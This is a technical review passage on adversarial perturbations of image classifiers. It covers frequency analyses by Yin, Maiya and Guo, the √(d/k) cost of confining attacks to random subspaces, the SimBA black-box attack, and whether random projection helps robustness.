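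The same reasoning extends to a whole row of N pixels if the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Treat the row as a ring, so that its ends meet, and write the covariance as c(r) for pixels r places apart. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave with entries e^(2πikj/N), where j is the pixel and k the frequency, gives

Σⱼ c(i − j) e^(2πikj/N) = λₖ e^(2πiki/N), with λₖ = Σᵣ c(r) e^(−2πikr/N).

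(The first i in each exponent is the imaginary unit, while the i in c(i − j) and the last i on the right-hand side of the first equation label a pixel.) Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix only scales it, so the wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along it. In natural images, this variance falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so the variance along a wave with 16 cycles across the image is about 1/256 of the variance along a wave with one cycle.

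The principal components of real photographs only resemble waves, because photographs do not wrap around at their edges and their subjects tend to be near the centre. On MNIST, the correspondence between principal components and spatial frequencies fails for the lowest-variance components, because these mostly describe the blank border.

High-frequency waves also outnumber low-frequency ones. In a two-dimensional image, only a quarter of the waves are in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency therefore has three quarters of its energy in the other waves.

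### How training changes the frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that projected gradient descent perturbations for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a roughly uniform spectrum. They were high-frequency only by comparison with natural images, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

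Yin and colleagues also tested which frequencies affect the label. They added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. Consistent with this, adversarial training raised accuracy on blurred images from 72.7% to 82.1%, but lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, from 90.0% to 72.6%.

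A plausible reason for the ordinary network's sensitivity to high frequencies is that they carry information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images with the low frequencies removed, and it reached 50% accuracy, although people could barely see the remaining patterns. They connect these patterns with the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

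Two other measurements support the shift towards low frequencies. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found more low-frequency energy in the perturbations of an adversarially trained ImageNet network than in those of an ordinary one. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that a network that relied more on low frequencies than an ordinary network also had perturbations more concentrated at those frequencies.

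In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They computed the principal components of many such images for 18 networks. These components were barely better aligned with those of natural images than chance. The frequency spectra for more robust networks came closer to those of natural images but did not reproduce the 1/f² decline.

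To estimate how many directions the generated images filled, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal components. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and d if the variance is equal along all d components. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class.

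The starting noise probably accounts for much of the first figure. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a small change is enough to make an ordinary network classify an image with high confidence, so the altered images still consist mostly of noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which images a network assigns to a class than about the small perturbations that make it misclassify real photographs.

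### Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet

Some frequencies may be more useful to an attacker than others even when the spectrum is uniform. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, confined attacks on ImageNet classifiers to low frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, and allowed only the lowest-frequency fraction r of the waves in each direction. They ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack within the resulting subspaces.

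| Fraction r | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all waves) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With only 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared error was 2.5 times as large, so the perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. If the classifier were linear around each image, the squared length of the shortest perturbation in a subspace would be inversely proportional to the subspace's share of the gradient's squared length. By this rough estimate, these dimensions held about 40% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1.6% if the spectrum were uniform.

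Random noise showed a similar pattern. When Guo and colleagues added noise of equal length to 1,000 ImageNet images, it changed the labels most often at r = 1/8 and least often when it included all frequencies. Noise limited to the very lowest frequencies changed labels less often than noise at r = 1/8, which again suggests a peak below the middle of the spectrum but above its bottom end.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks do better simply because they search fewer dimensions. They restricted attacks on the leading defences from a 2017 competition to different sets of frequencies, and the attacks improved only when the low frequencies remained available. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. However, these perturbations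 were visible at the competition's ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same tendency in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. They choose the first direction to try from the frequency content of the clean image, before querying the classifier. These directions were better aligned with the sign of the gradient than random ones and reached the decision boundary at a shorter distance. The frequencies in an image therefore give some indication of where the classifier is sensitive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations simply avoid the directions in which images vary.

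### Differences between datasets

The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also appears within a single study. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) computed gradients during attacks on a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and split them into 64 frequencies. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the gradients leaned towards high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them towards low ones. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the gradients already lay in the low and middle frequencies with ordinary training, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

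Results from attacks confined to one frequency at a time were consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary network, and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, the ranking of frequencies by attack effectiveness stayed the same after adversarial training.

Maiya and colleagues then trained networks on images with some frequencies missing and tested them on complete images. When they dropped 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network can evidently learn nearly as well from the remaining frequencies, so it needs the lowest ones less than an ImageNet network does.

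Image size does not seem to explain the difference, because the pattern remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the images from the two larger datasets. The pattern also appeared in VGG-16, which has a different architecture. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) applied the Fourier transform to input gradients and found that the frequencies a network was most sensitive to depended on its architecture and training method as well as on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they attribute the pattern to the dataset alone.

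Yin and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues also have a smaller disagreement about CIFAR-10 itself. The former saw a uniform spectrum, while the latter saw a bias towards high frequencies. Yin and colleagues plotted finished perturbations, Maiya and colleagues plotted gradients, and they used different networks. Maiya and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of their plots by histogram equalisation. This shows which frequencies have larger values but exaggerates small differences between them.

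### How the norm and the measure affect the answer

The norm used to limit a perturbation's size can add high frequencies that do not affect the classifier's score. Suppose the weight vector of a linear classifier is a single slow sine wave. The best ℓ2 perturbation is the same wave with its sign reversed, so all of its energy is at one low frequency. The best ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel by the full budget, so it is a square wave. It has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and 19% at higher frequencies, which have no effect on the score because they are perpendicular to the weight vector.

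Maiya and colleagues note the same leakage in their ℓ∞ attacks, but when they repeated their gradient measurements with ℓ2 attacks, the differences between datasets remained. So the norm affects the exact spectrum of a perturbation, but it does not explain why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ.

The answer can depend on the measure, even for a single perturbation. In the earlier example with three groups of components, a perturbation might have a coefficient of 3 along each middle component and 1 along every other component.

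| Measure | Top 12 | Middle 660 | Lowest 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data's variance | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Share of summed absolute coefficients | 0.3% | 45% | 55% |
| Share of energy | 0.1% | 71% | 29% |
| Energy per component | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Energy relative to the data's variance (top group = 1) | 1 | about 1,200 | 14,000 |

Most of this perturbation lies in the lowest group when measured by summed absolute coefficients, but in the middle group when measured by energy. After whitening (last row), the perturbation is by far the largest along the lowest components, even though it has no more energy along each of them than along each of the top ones.

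This explains how Hendrycks and Gimpel could report an emphasis on the last components while Mouton found the peak in the middle, and how Yin and colleagues could describe the same perturbations as both uniform and relatively high-frequency. The low-frequency result of Guo and colleagues is instead about how long a perturbation has to be when the attacker can use only certain directions.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is a multiple of the weight vector, so each component's share of the perturbation's energy equals its share of the change in score. The two shares can differ for ℓ∞ perturbations, as in the square wave example, and for networks whose gradient changes direction along the perturbation. Attacks confined to a group of components, or tests that remove the group from a perturbation, measure the group's effect on the classifier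 more directly than its share of the energy does.

None of these measures gives the number of directions a classifier is sensitive to. A change to a single pixel lies along one direction in input space, but its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. Conversely, the low-frequency subspace in which Guo and colleagues' attack always succeeded has 2,352 dimensions, and different images may need different directions within it.

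## How an attacker confined to a random subspace still succeeds

Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet can succeed with 1/64 of the input dimensions, partly because classifiers are sensitive to low frequencies. A random subspace lacks this advantage, but an attacker can succeed in it by using a longer perturbation. In this setting, the classifier receives the whole input, and only the perturbation δ has to lie in the subspace V.

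### What confinement costs

Take a two-label linear classifier with weight vector w, and let P be the projection onto V. For any δ in V, w·δ = (Pw)·δ, because the part of w perpendicular to V contributes nothing. The shortest perturbation in V that changes the label therefore lies along Pw, and its length is

m_V = |f(x)|/‖Pw‖ = m · ‖w‖/‖Pw‖,

where m is the margin distance. A random k-dimensional subspace keeps about k/d of the squared length of a fixed vector, so ‖Pw‖ is about √(k/d) times ‖w‖, and

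m_V ≈ √(d/k) · m.

In the earlier example, where d = 3,072 and m is about 3.6, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 11 in a 307-dimensional random subspace and about 36 in a 31-dimensional one.

The component of this perturbation along w has length m, as in the unconfined attack. The rest is perpendicular to w and has no effect. At k/d = 1%, the perturbation makes an angle of 84° with w, and the perpendicular part makes up 99% of its squared length. Only a subspace exactly perpendicular to w would stop the attacker altogether, and the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

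Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, made this estimate precise. For a linear classifier with C labels and any small number τ, they prove that

c₁√(d/k) · m ≤ m_V ≤ c₂√(d/k) · m

with probability at least 1 − 2(C + 1)τ, where

c₁ = (1 + 2√(ln(1/τ)/k) + 2 ln(1/τ)/k)^(−1/2),

c₂ = max(τ^(2/k)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − τ^(2/k))))^(−1/2).

Neither c₁ nor c₂ depends on d. With ten labels, k = 250 and a probability of 95%, c₁ is 0.86 and c₂ is 1.20, so the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. For a single random direction the range is much wider, from 0.26 to about 200 even with two labels, because one direction can be almost perpendicular to w.

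### Curved boundaries

A confined perturbation runs mostly parallel to the decision boundary, so even a slight curve in the boundary can matter. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R) over a distance s along that plane. Here s is about √(d/k) · m, so the departure is about (d/k)m²/(2R). This is small compared with m only if R is much larger than (d/k)m.

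The theorem for non-linear classifiers has a condition of this form. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ of the boundary between two labels as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on both sides, even at its most sharply bent point. They require

κ · m_j ≤ (0.2/c₂²) · k/d

for every rival label j whose boundary is close enough to matter, where m_j is the distance to that boundary. The √(d/k) law then holds with 0.875c₁ and 1.45c₂ in place of c₁ and c₂, with probability at least 1 − 4(C + 2)τ. When c₂ is close to 1, the condition lets the boundary move by about a tenth of the margin distance. At k/d = 1%, R has to be at least 500 times the margin distance, and at 0.1% at least 5,000 times.

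The condition treats each pair of labels separately because the decision boundary has infinite curvature where three regions meet, even in a linear classifier. The theorem also assumes smooth boundaries, which ReLU networks lack, so only experiments can show whether the law holds for them.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this law on LeNet (for MNIST and CIFAR-10) and on VGG-F and VGG-19 (for ImageNet). For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace and searched for the shortest perturbation with and without the restriction. They divided the ratio of the restricted length to the unrestricted length by √(d/k), so a result of 1 would match the law exactly. The averages were 1.00 or 1.01 with a quarter of the dimensions, and between 1.04 and 1.10 with 1% of them. The spread was widest on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.34 when the subspace had 1% of the 784 dimensions,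 or about eight. In a subspace that small, the random choice of subspace would by itself give an exactly linear classifier a standard deviation of about 0.33.

They could not measure κ directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, each containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries were nearly flat except where two of them met. This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that curvature was much stronger in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random ones.

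The subspace need not be perfectly random for the attack to succeed. Fawzi and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a flower using combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes. These patterns spanned a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the input space. A combination too faint to see made the network label the flower a pineapple.

### Success rates under different norms

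Godfrey and colleagues measured success rates instead of distances. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, using 16 steps of projected gradient descent. For each image, they drew a new subspace and kept the perturbation inside it. In most experiments, this subspace was the span of k randomly chosen input coordinates. They combined 32 choices of subspace dimension with 32 perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight with eight on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 images.

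For each norm, the curves of success against budget had almost the same shape for every k. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets they nearly coincided when plotted against

ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm of the budget. For ℓ2, q = 2 and the expression contains √(k/d), in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. For ℓ∞, q = 1 and the expression is ε · k/d, so the cost of confinement is much higher.

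Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier. In a coordinate subspace, their earlier formula for the smallest perturbation becomes |f(x)|/‖w_V‖_q, where w_V contains only the k weights the attacker can use. The sum of |wᵢ|^q over these weights is on average k/d of the sum over all weights, so ‖w_V‖_q ≈ (k/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker who loses some coordinates can make larger changes to the others, but an ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so losing nine tenths of the coordinates typically removes nine tenths of the effect.

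The close fit supports the linear explanation of adversarial perturbations. A rival analysis by Ali Shafahi and co-workers, based on high-dimensional geometry, gives an expression that does not depend on k for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this analysis refuted, because it rests on a chain of inequalities that other approximations might change.

They also report that the success rate falls markedly only when k/d drops below about 10%. The formula has no threshold. Under an ℓ∞ budget, keeping 10% of the coordinates has the same effect as keeping all of them and cutting the budget to a tenth. That reduction makes little difference if the original budget was more than ten times what most images required, so the 10% figure depends on the budgets tested. The success rates also include images that the network misclassified without any attack, so on ImageNet they start at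 about 27%.

The formula fails for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. In this case 1/q = 0, so confinement should not raise the necessary budget. The best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. A random choice of coordinates usually excludes that one, but the largest weight among the chosen coordinates may be almost as large. If the weights are Gaussian, Godfrey and colleagues' estimate implies that keeping 78 of MNIST's 784 coordinates raises the necessary budget by about 30%. This correction fitted the smallest subspaces fairly well but overcorrected for the middle-sized ones.

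### One per cent of ImageNet

An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of ImageNet's 150,528 input dimensions, or about 1,505, needs a perturbation ten times the usual ℓ2 length. For CaffeNet, the typical distance to the decision boundary was roughly 52 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the confined perturbation would have a length of about 520. This is only about 1% of the length of an average image. Fawzi and colleagues also think a tenfold increase might still be imperceptible in complex images.

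An attacker confined to 1% of the coordinates needs an ℓ∞ budget 100 times as large. If changing every coordinate by one brightness step was enough before, the confined attacker must change each available coordinate by 100 steps. If the original attack needed three steps, the confined one would need 300, which exceeds the pixel range. This hundredfold increase is consistent with the tenfold increase in ℓ2 length, because changing 1% as many coordinates by 100 times as much multiplies the ℓ2 length by 100 × √0.01 = 10.

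The hundredfold increase applies to coordinate subspaces. In a Gaussian random subspace, the attacker can still spread the perturbation over every pixel. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, the attacker then needs an ℓ∞ budget at least 10 times larger, and scaling Pw to fit the budget succeeds when it is about 46 times larger. Godfrey and colleagues tested Gaussian subspaces only on MNIST with ℓ2 budgets, where the results resembled those for coordinate subspaces.

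### Gradients that differ between inputs

The derivation for a linear classifier uses a single vector w, but a network's gradient changes from one input to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a lemma for this case. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), a random k-dimensional subspace is adversarially

(√(k/d) − t, 2exp(−t²d/2))-viable.

Projecting the gradient onto a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space keeps at least a fraction √(k/d) − t of its length, except with probability at most 2exp(−t²d/2) over the choice of input and subspace. For a subspace with 1% of ImageNet's dimensions and t = 0.01, the projection keeps at least 9% of the length about 99.9% of the time. The proof applies the rule for a fixed vector to the gradient at one input and then averages over inputs, so it does not require gradients at different inputs to be similar. They do need to be similar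 for a subspace computed from the leading gradient directions to be useful.

To turn this lemma into a guarantee about fooling the classifier, they also need a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. Let L be that limit, α the fraction of the gradient's length that V keeps, and m_f = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ the linear estimate of the margin distance. The attack succeeds if

m_f ≤ min(αε/2, α²‖∇f(x)‖/(2L)).

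For a random subspace, α² is about k/d, so the second limit tightens in proportion to k/d, as the curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues does. The first limit implies a budget of about 2√(d/k) · m_f, twice the budget needed against a linear classifier.

Dohmatob and colleagues point out that a subspace can be very small before the attacker needs a prohibitively long perturbation. If its dimension k is about √d, or 388 for ImageNet, the perturbation must be roughly 20 times as long as the unconfined one. That could still be much shorter than the image itself.

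### Attacking a few random pixels

They cite an existing attack as evidence that such subspaces work in practice. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, which uses a classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. SimBA picks a random input coordinate that it has not yet tried and adds 0.2 to it. If this does not lower the probability of the correct label, it tries subtracting 0.2 instead. It keeps any change that lowers the probability and continues until the label changes.

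On 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA fooled a ResNet-50 98.6% of the time, with perturbations of average ℓ2 length 3.98. This is a stronger example than Dohmatob and colleagues suggest, because SimBA changed fewer coordinates than they report. They describe it as perturbing as few as 1,665 random coordinates, but in the original paper 1,665 is the average number of queries to the classifier. Each step takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries, so SimBA tried roughly 1,150 coordinates per image. Each change it keeps adds 0.2² to the squared length, so a perturbation of length 3.98 changes about 400 coordinates, or less than 0.3% of the total.

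The √(d/k) law gives a length of the same order. An attacker limited to 1,150 random coordinates needs a perturbation about 11 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. The estimated boundary distance for CaffeNet is about 0.2 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the shortest perturbation within those coordinates would be about 2.3 long. SimBA's perturbations are longer, as expected when every coordinate gets an equal step, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

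### Do class regions fill the input space?

Salvatore and colleagues give another explanation for widespread vulnerability. They argue that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in almost every direction, so any other image is close to it. Their main evidence is that the images they generated from noise for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network have a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images.

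A second measure, based on the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample, gives about 20 dimensions for natural images of one class. In a set of dimension n, the second distance exceeds the first by a factor of more than u with probability u^(−n). The second distance is therefore more than 1% larger 82% of the time in 20 dimensions, but only 0.7% of the time in 500. For the ordinary network's images, the measure gives only a lower bound of 500, because an accurate estimate would require a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension.

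To relate dimension to distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as an n-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube of valid images is approximately

(D − n)/6 + max(0, √(n/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, they report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (For the semi-axes they chose, between 6 and 30, the formula gives only 11 at full dimension, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

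In this model, high dimension explains only part of why adversarial perturbations are so short. Reducing the squared distance from 500 to 50 shortens the distance itself from about 22 to 7, a factor of about three. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations averaging only 0.17 in length on CIFAR-10, so something else has to account for the remaining factor of about 40.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. As they had predicted, more robust networks had lower-dimensional class sets, and random images were further from those sets. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. ImageNet networks followed the same trend, and the class sets of an ordinary ResNet-50 filled more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. Only the lowest-dimensional class sets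 of the most robust networks yielded some recognisable images, such as a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80.

These are correlations, and robust training changes much else about a network. The participation ratio measures only how evenly the sampled images spread out, and the starting noise probably inflates it. It is not strictly the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Confidence varies continuously, so that set contains a small ball around each of its images and has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

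The confidence threshold may exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks often classify real photographs with at least 95% confidence, but robust ones typically do so with 60–70%, so a 90% threshold is harder for the robust ones to reach. Salvatore and colleagues checked their distances by starting from natural images instead of noise. For one class, trucks, the distances from natural images were slightly shorter than those from noise but strongly correlated with them. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it doesn't support the estimates of dimension.

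### Reaching a class through a random subspace

In an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured class regions by a different method. For each target class, they drew a random k-dimensional subspace through a training image of another class and searched it for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if the search starts to succeed at k = k*, they estimate the dimension of the class region as D − k*. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the estimate was more than 3,000 for all ten classes, so fewer than 72 random dimensions were enough to reach any of them.

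However, the search had no limit on how far it could move from the starting image. This method would assign 3,071 dimensions to each class region of a two-label linear classifier, because almost every line through an image crosses the boundary somewhere. The result is good evidence that small random subspaces reach every class, but not that they reach it close to the starting image. If the boundary is roughly flat, reaching it through 72 random dimensions takes a perturbation about 6.5 times as long as the shortest one.

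Fort and colleagues also found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found the reverse. The two papers tested robustness differently, and Fort and colleagues used Gaussian noise and common image corruptions rather than adversarial perturbations. They also estimated dimension differently, Fort and colleagues from whether a random subspace meets the region and Salvatore and colleagues from how widely a set of generated images spreads. High dimension by either measure is therefore not a reliable sign of adversarial fragility on its own.

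### Few steep directions, many usable ones

A classifier can have one steepest direction and still have thousands of directions that change its answer. If d/k perpendicular random subspaces fill the input space of a linear classifier, the √(d/k) law implies that each contains a harmful direction at a budget of about √(d/k) · m. This gives d/k perpendicular harmful directions, the same count as in the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives approximate values for d = 3,072.

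| ℓ2 budget ÷ margin distance | Perpendicular harmful directions | Dimensions a random subspace needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 4 | 768 |
| 10 | 100 | 31 |
| 55 | 3,072 | 1 |

Studies that use small budgets therefore tend to find few harmful directions, and studies that allow long perturbations tend to find many.

In SimBA's test of a real network on one ImageNet photograph, raising or lowering a randomly chosen pixel value reduced the probability of the correct label for 73% of the values tried. Adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave reduced it for 98% of the waves tried. Most directions therefore have at least a weak effect, and an attacker with a large enough budget can combine a few hundred of them.

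## What projection to a random subspace does to signal and perturbation

An attacker confined to a random subspace needs a longer perturbation. If the classifier is confined instead, a shorter perturbation is enough for an attacker who knows the subspace. The derivation uses only the k/d rule for fixed vectors and a two-label linear classifier.

### Fixed weights

We subtract the mean image from the data and assume the decision boundary passes through the origin, so the score is w·x and m = |w·x|/‖w‖. The classifier keeps its weights but receives Px instead of x. A random subspace has no preferred direction, so the average of P over all subspaces is (k/d)I. The average score is then (k/d)(w·x), and a perturbation δ chosen without knowledge of the subspace changes it by (k/d)(w·δ) on average. The signal and the perturbation shrink by the same average factor, so the projection does not selectively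 filter out the perturbation. Similarly, in Johnson and Rim's test, removing seven random directions from perturbations hardly reduced attack success.

An adaptive attacker aims at the weights that the classifier now effectively has, Pw, whose length is about √(k/d)‖w‖. The shortest harmful perturbation lies along Pw and has length

|w·Px|/‖Pw‖ ≈ (k/d)|w·x| / (√(k/d)‖w‖) = √(k/d) · m.

At k/d = 0.1, this is 32% of the original margin distance. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, where m is about 3.6.

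| Who is confined to V | Attacker's direction | Length needed | At k/d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | w | m | 3.6 |
| Classifier, and the attacker does not know V | w | m | 3.6 |
| Classifier, and the attacker knows V | Pw | √(k/d) · m | 1.1 |
| Attacker | Pw | √(d/k) · m | 11 |

### How many dimensions the score needs

These are averages, and the score in any one subspace may be far from its average. Let u = w/‖w‖ and split the image into x = mu + x⊥, where x⊥ is perpendicular to w. Then

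u·Px = m‖Pu‖² + (Pu)·x⊥.

The first term is close to (k/d)m. The second would be zero without the projection, but Pu no longer points along u. The part of Pu perpendicular to u has length √((k/d)(1 − k/d)) and a random direction, so its dot product with x⊥ has mean zero and a standard deviation of about ‖x‖√(k(1 − k/d))/d. Dividing the signal by this standard deviation gives

√k · (m/‖x‖) / √(1 − k/d).

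When k is much smaller than d, the score is reliable only if k is well above (‖x‖/m)². Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image minus the mean has a length of around 14. This makes (‖x‖/m)² about 15 when m = 3.6, but 4,900 when m = 0.2, which is close to what Carlini and Wagner measured on an undefended network. The second value is more than the 3,072 dimensions available.

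The factor √(1 − k/d) matters when k is close to d, because the random term vanishes when the subspace is the whole space. For m = 0.2, the signal equals one standard deviation of the random term at k = 1,888 and two at k = 2,656. At k = 307, it is only 0.26 standard deviations, so the classifier gives the original label in about 60% of subspaces.

Someone who measures robustness by the average distance from the image to the new boundary could miss this failure. At k = 307, that average is still about 0.2, because the random term moves the boundary far away as often as it moves the boundary close, but the image is on the wrong side in 40% of subspaces.

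### The same condition in learning theory

The ratio γ = m/‖x‖ also determines how easy a linear classification problem is to learn. *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (Arriaga and Vempala, 2006) showed that a constant number of examples is enough to learn a linear boundary with a wide margin, regardless of the number of input coordinates. *Visual Categorization with Random Projection* (Arriaga, Rutter and colleagues) later summarised the 2006 method as projecting the data onto a random low-dimensional subspace and training a margin-based classifier there.

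Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, states how many dimensions this takes. If a boundary through the origin separates the data with a normalised margin of at least γ, then

k = O((1/γ²) log(1/(ηρ)))

dimensions are enough. With probability at least 1 − ρ, some boundary in the subspace separates all but a share η of the data with a margin of at least γ/2. Since 1/γ² = (‖x‖/m)², this is the condition derived above, apart from the logarithm and a constant.

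γ is also the size of the shortest harmful perturbation relative to the image, 1.4% when m = 0.2 and ‖x‖ = 14. A small random subspace is therefore safe for accuracy when the classes already have a wide margin, and this is the case in which the classifier needs a defence least. The theorem concerns the best available boundary, however, and a network's own margin distance may be far below what the data allow.

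Whether classes stay separate after random projection depends on the margin relative to the size of the data. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) shows this with four points at (±a, ±1), labelled by whether the second coordinate is positive. The absolute margin is 1 for every a, but projection onto a random line keeps the classes separate half the time when a = 1, 6% of the time when a = 10, and 0.9% of the time when a = 70. *Random Projections for Linear Support Vector Machines* (2012) reports that projection preserves the margin if it preserves the geometry of the whole subspace containing the data, which requires projecting to at least as many dimensions as the data span.

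Shi and colleagues also prove that, given enough dimensions, the normalised margin survives for every training point at once. Their bound is too loose to help here, because for γ = 1/70 and 10,000 images it requires more than a million dimensions to guarantee any margin with 90% probability.

### Retraining inside the subspace

A classifier trained on projected images can choose better weights than Pw, but it cannot restore the distances between images. Projection shrinks the distance D between two fixed images of different classes to about √(k/d) · D, while the attacker can still put the whole perturbation budget inside the subspace. No boundary can be more than half the projected distance from both images, so if D = 4 and k/d = 0.1, the limit falls from 2 to about 0.63. A classifier with a margin distance of 0.2 before projection could still improve, but one with a margin distance of 1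 would have to get worse.

Many systems multiply the projected data by √(d/k) so that distances between images stay about the same. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021), for example, uses Gaussian matrices scaled in this way. This rescaling does not help the defence, because it also makes a perturbation inside the subspace √(d/k) times as long. A Gaussian matrix helps the attacker slightly more than an exact projection does, because it stretches some directions more than others. At k/d = 0.1, the stretch factors range from about 2.2 to 4.2.

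Retraining can still help if the original classifier relied on a fragile feature that the projection mixes with others. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, the most accurate classifier relied mainly on the precise second feature, and inputs were on average only 0.21 from its boundary. Projecting the data onto the diagonal line through (1, 1) mixes that feature with the noisy first one. The best classifier on that line is only 86% accurate, but the mean distance to its boundary is 1.56. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy is 77%, close to the 78% that the best linear classifier reaches under the same attack.

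The blurring works because the line has fewer dimensions than there are features. If the data vary strongly in only r directions, a subspace of dimension k > r still contains at least k − r dimensions perpendicular to all of them. The data vary little along those dimensions, so a classifier retrained in the subspace can again become vulnerable to small perturbations.

### When removing unused dimensions could pay

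The same count applies to dimensions in which the data do not vary at all, where training leaves a network's random starting weights unchanged. Suppose the data span r dimensions and are projected onto a random subspace of k dimensions. If k ≤ r, the projected data fill the subspace, so it has no unused dimensions. If k > r, k − r unused dimensions remain.

Melamed and colleagues' bound on the perturbation needed outside the data subspace scales with √(d/g), with g = d − r unused dimensions. For a new network on k inputs, with starting weights of variance 1/k, the corresponding factor is √(k/(k − r)). Let m_off be the distance to the boundary through unused dimensions and m_on the distance within the data subspace. Projection and retraining then change them to approximately

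√((1 − r/d)/(1 − r/k)) · m_off and √(k/d) · m_on.

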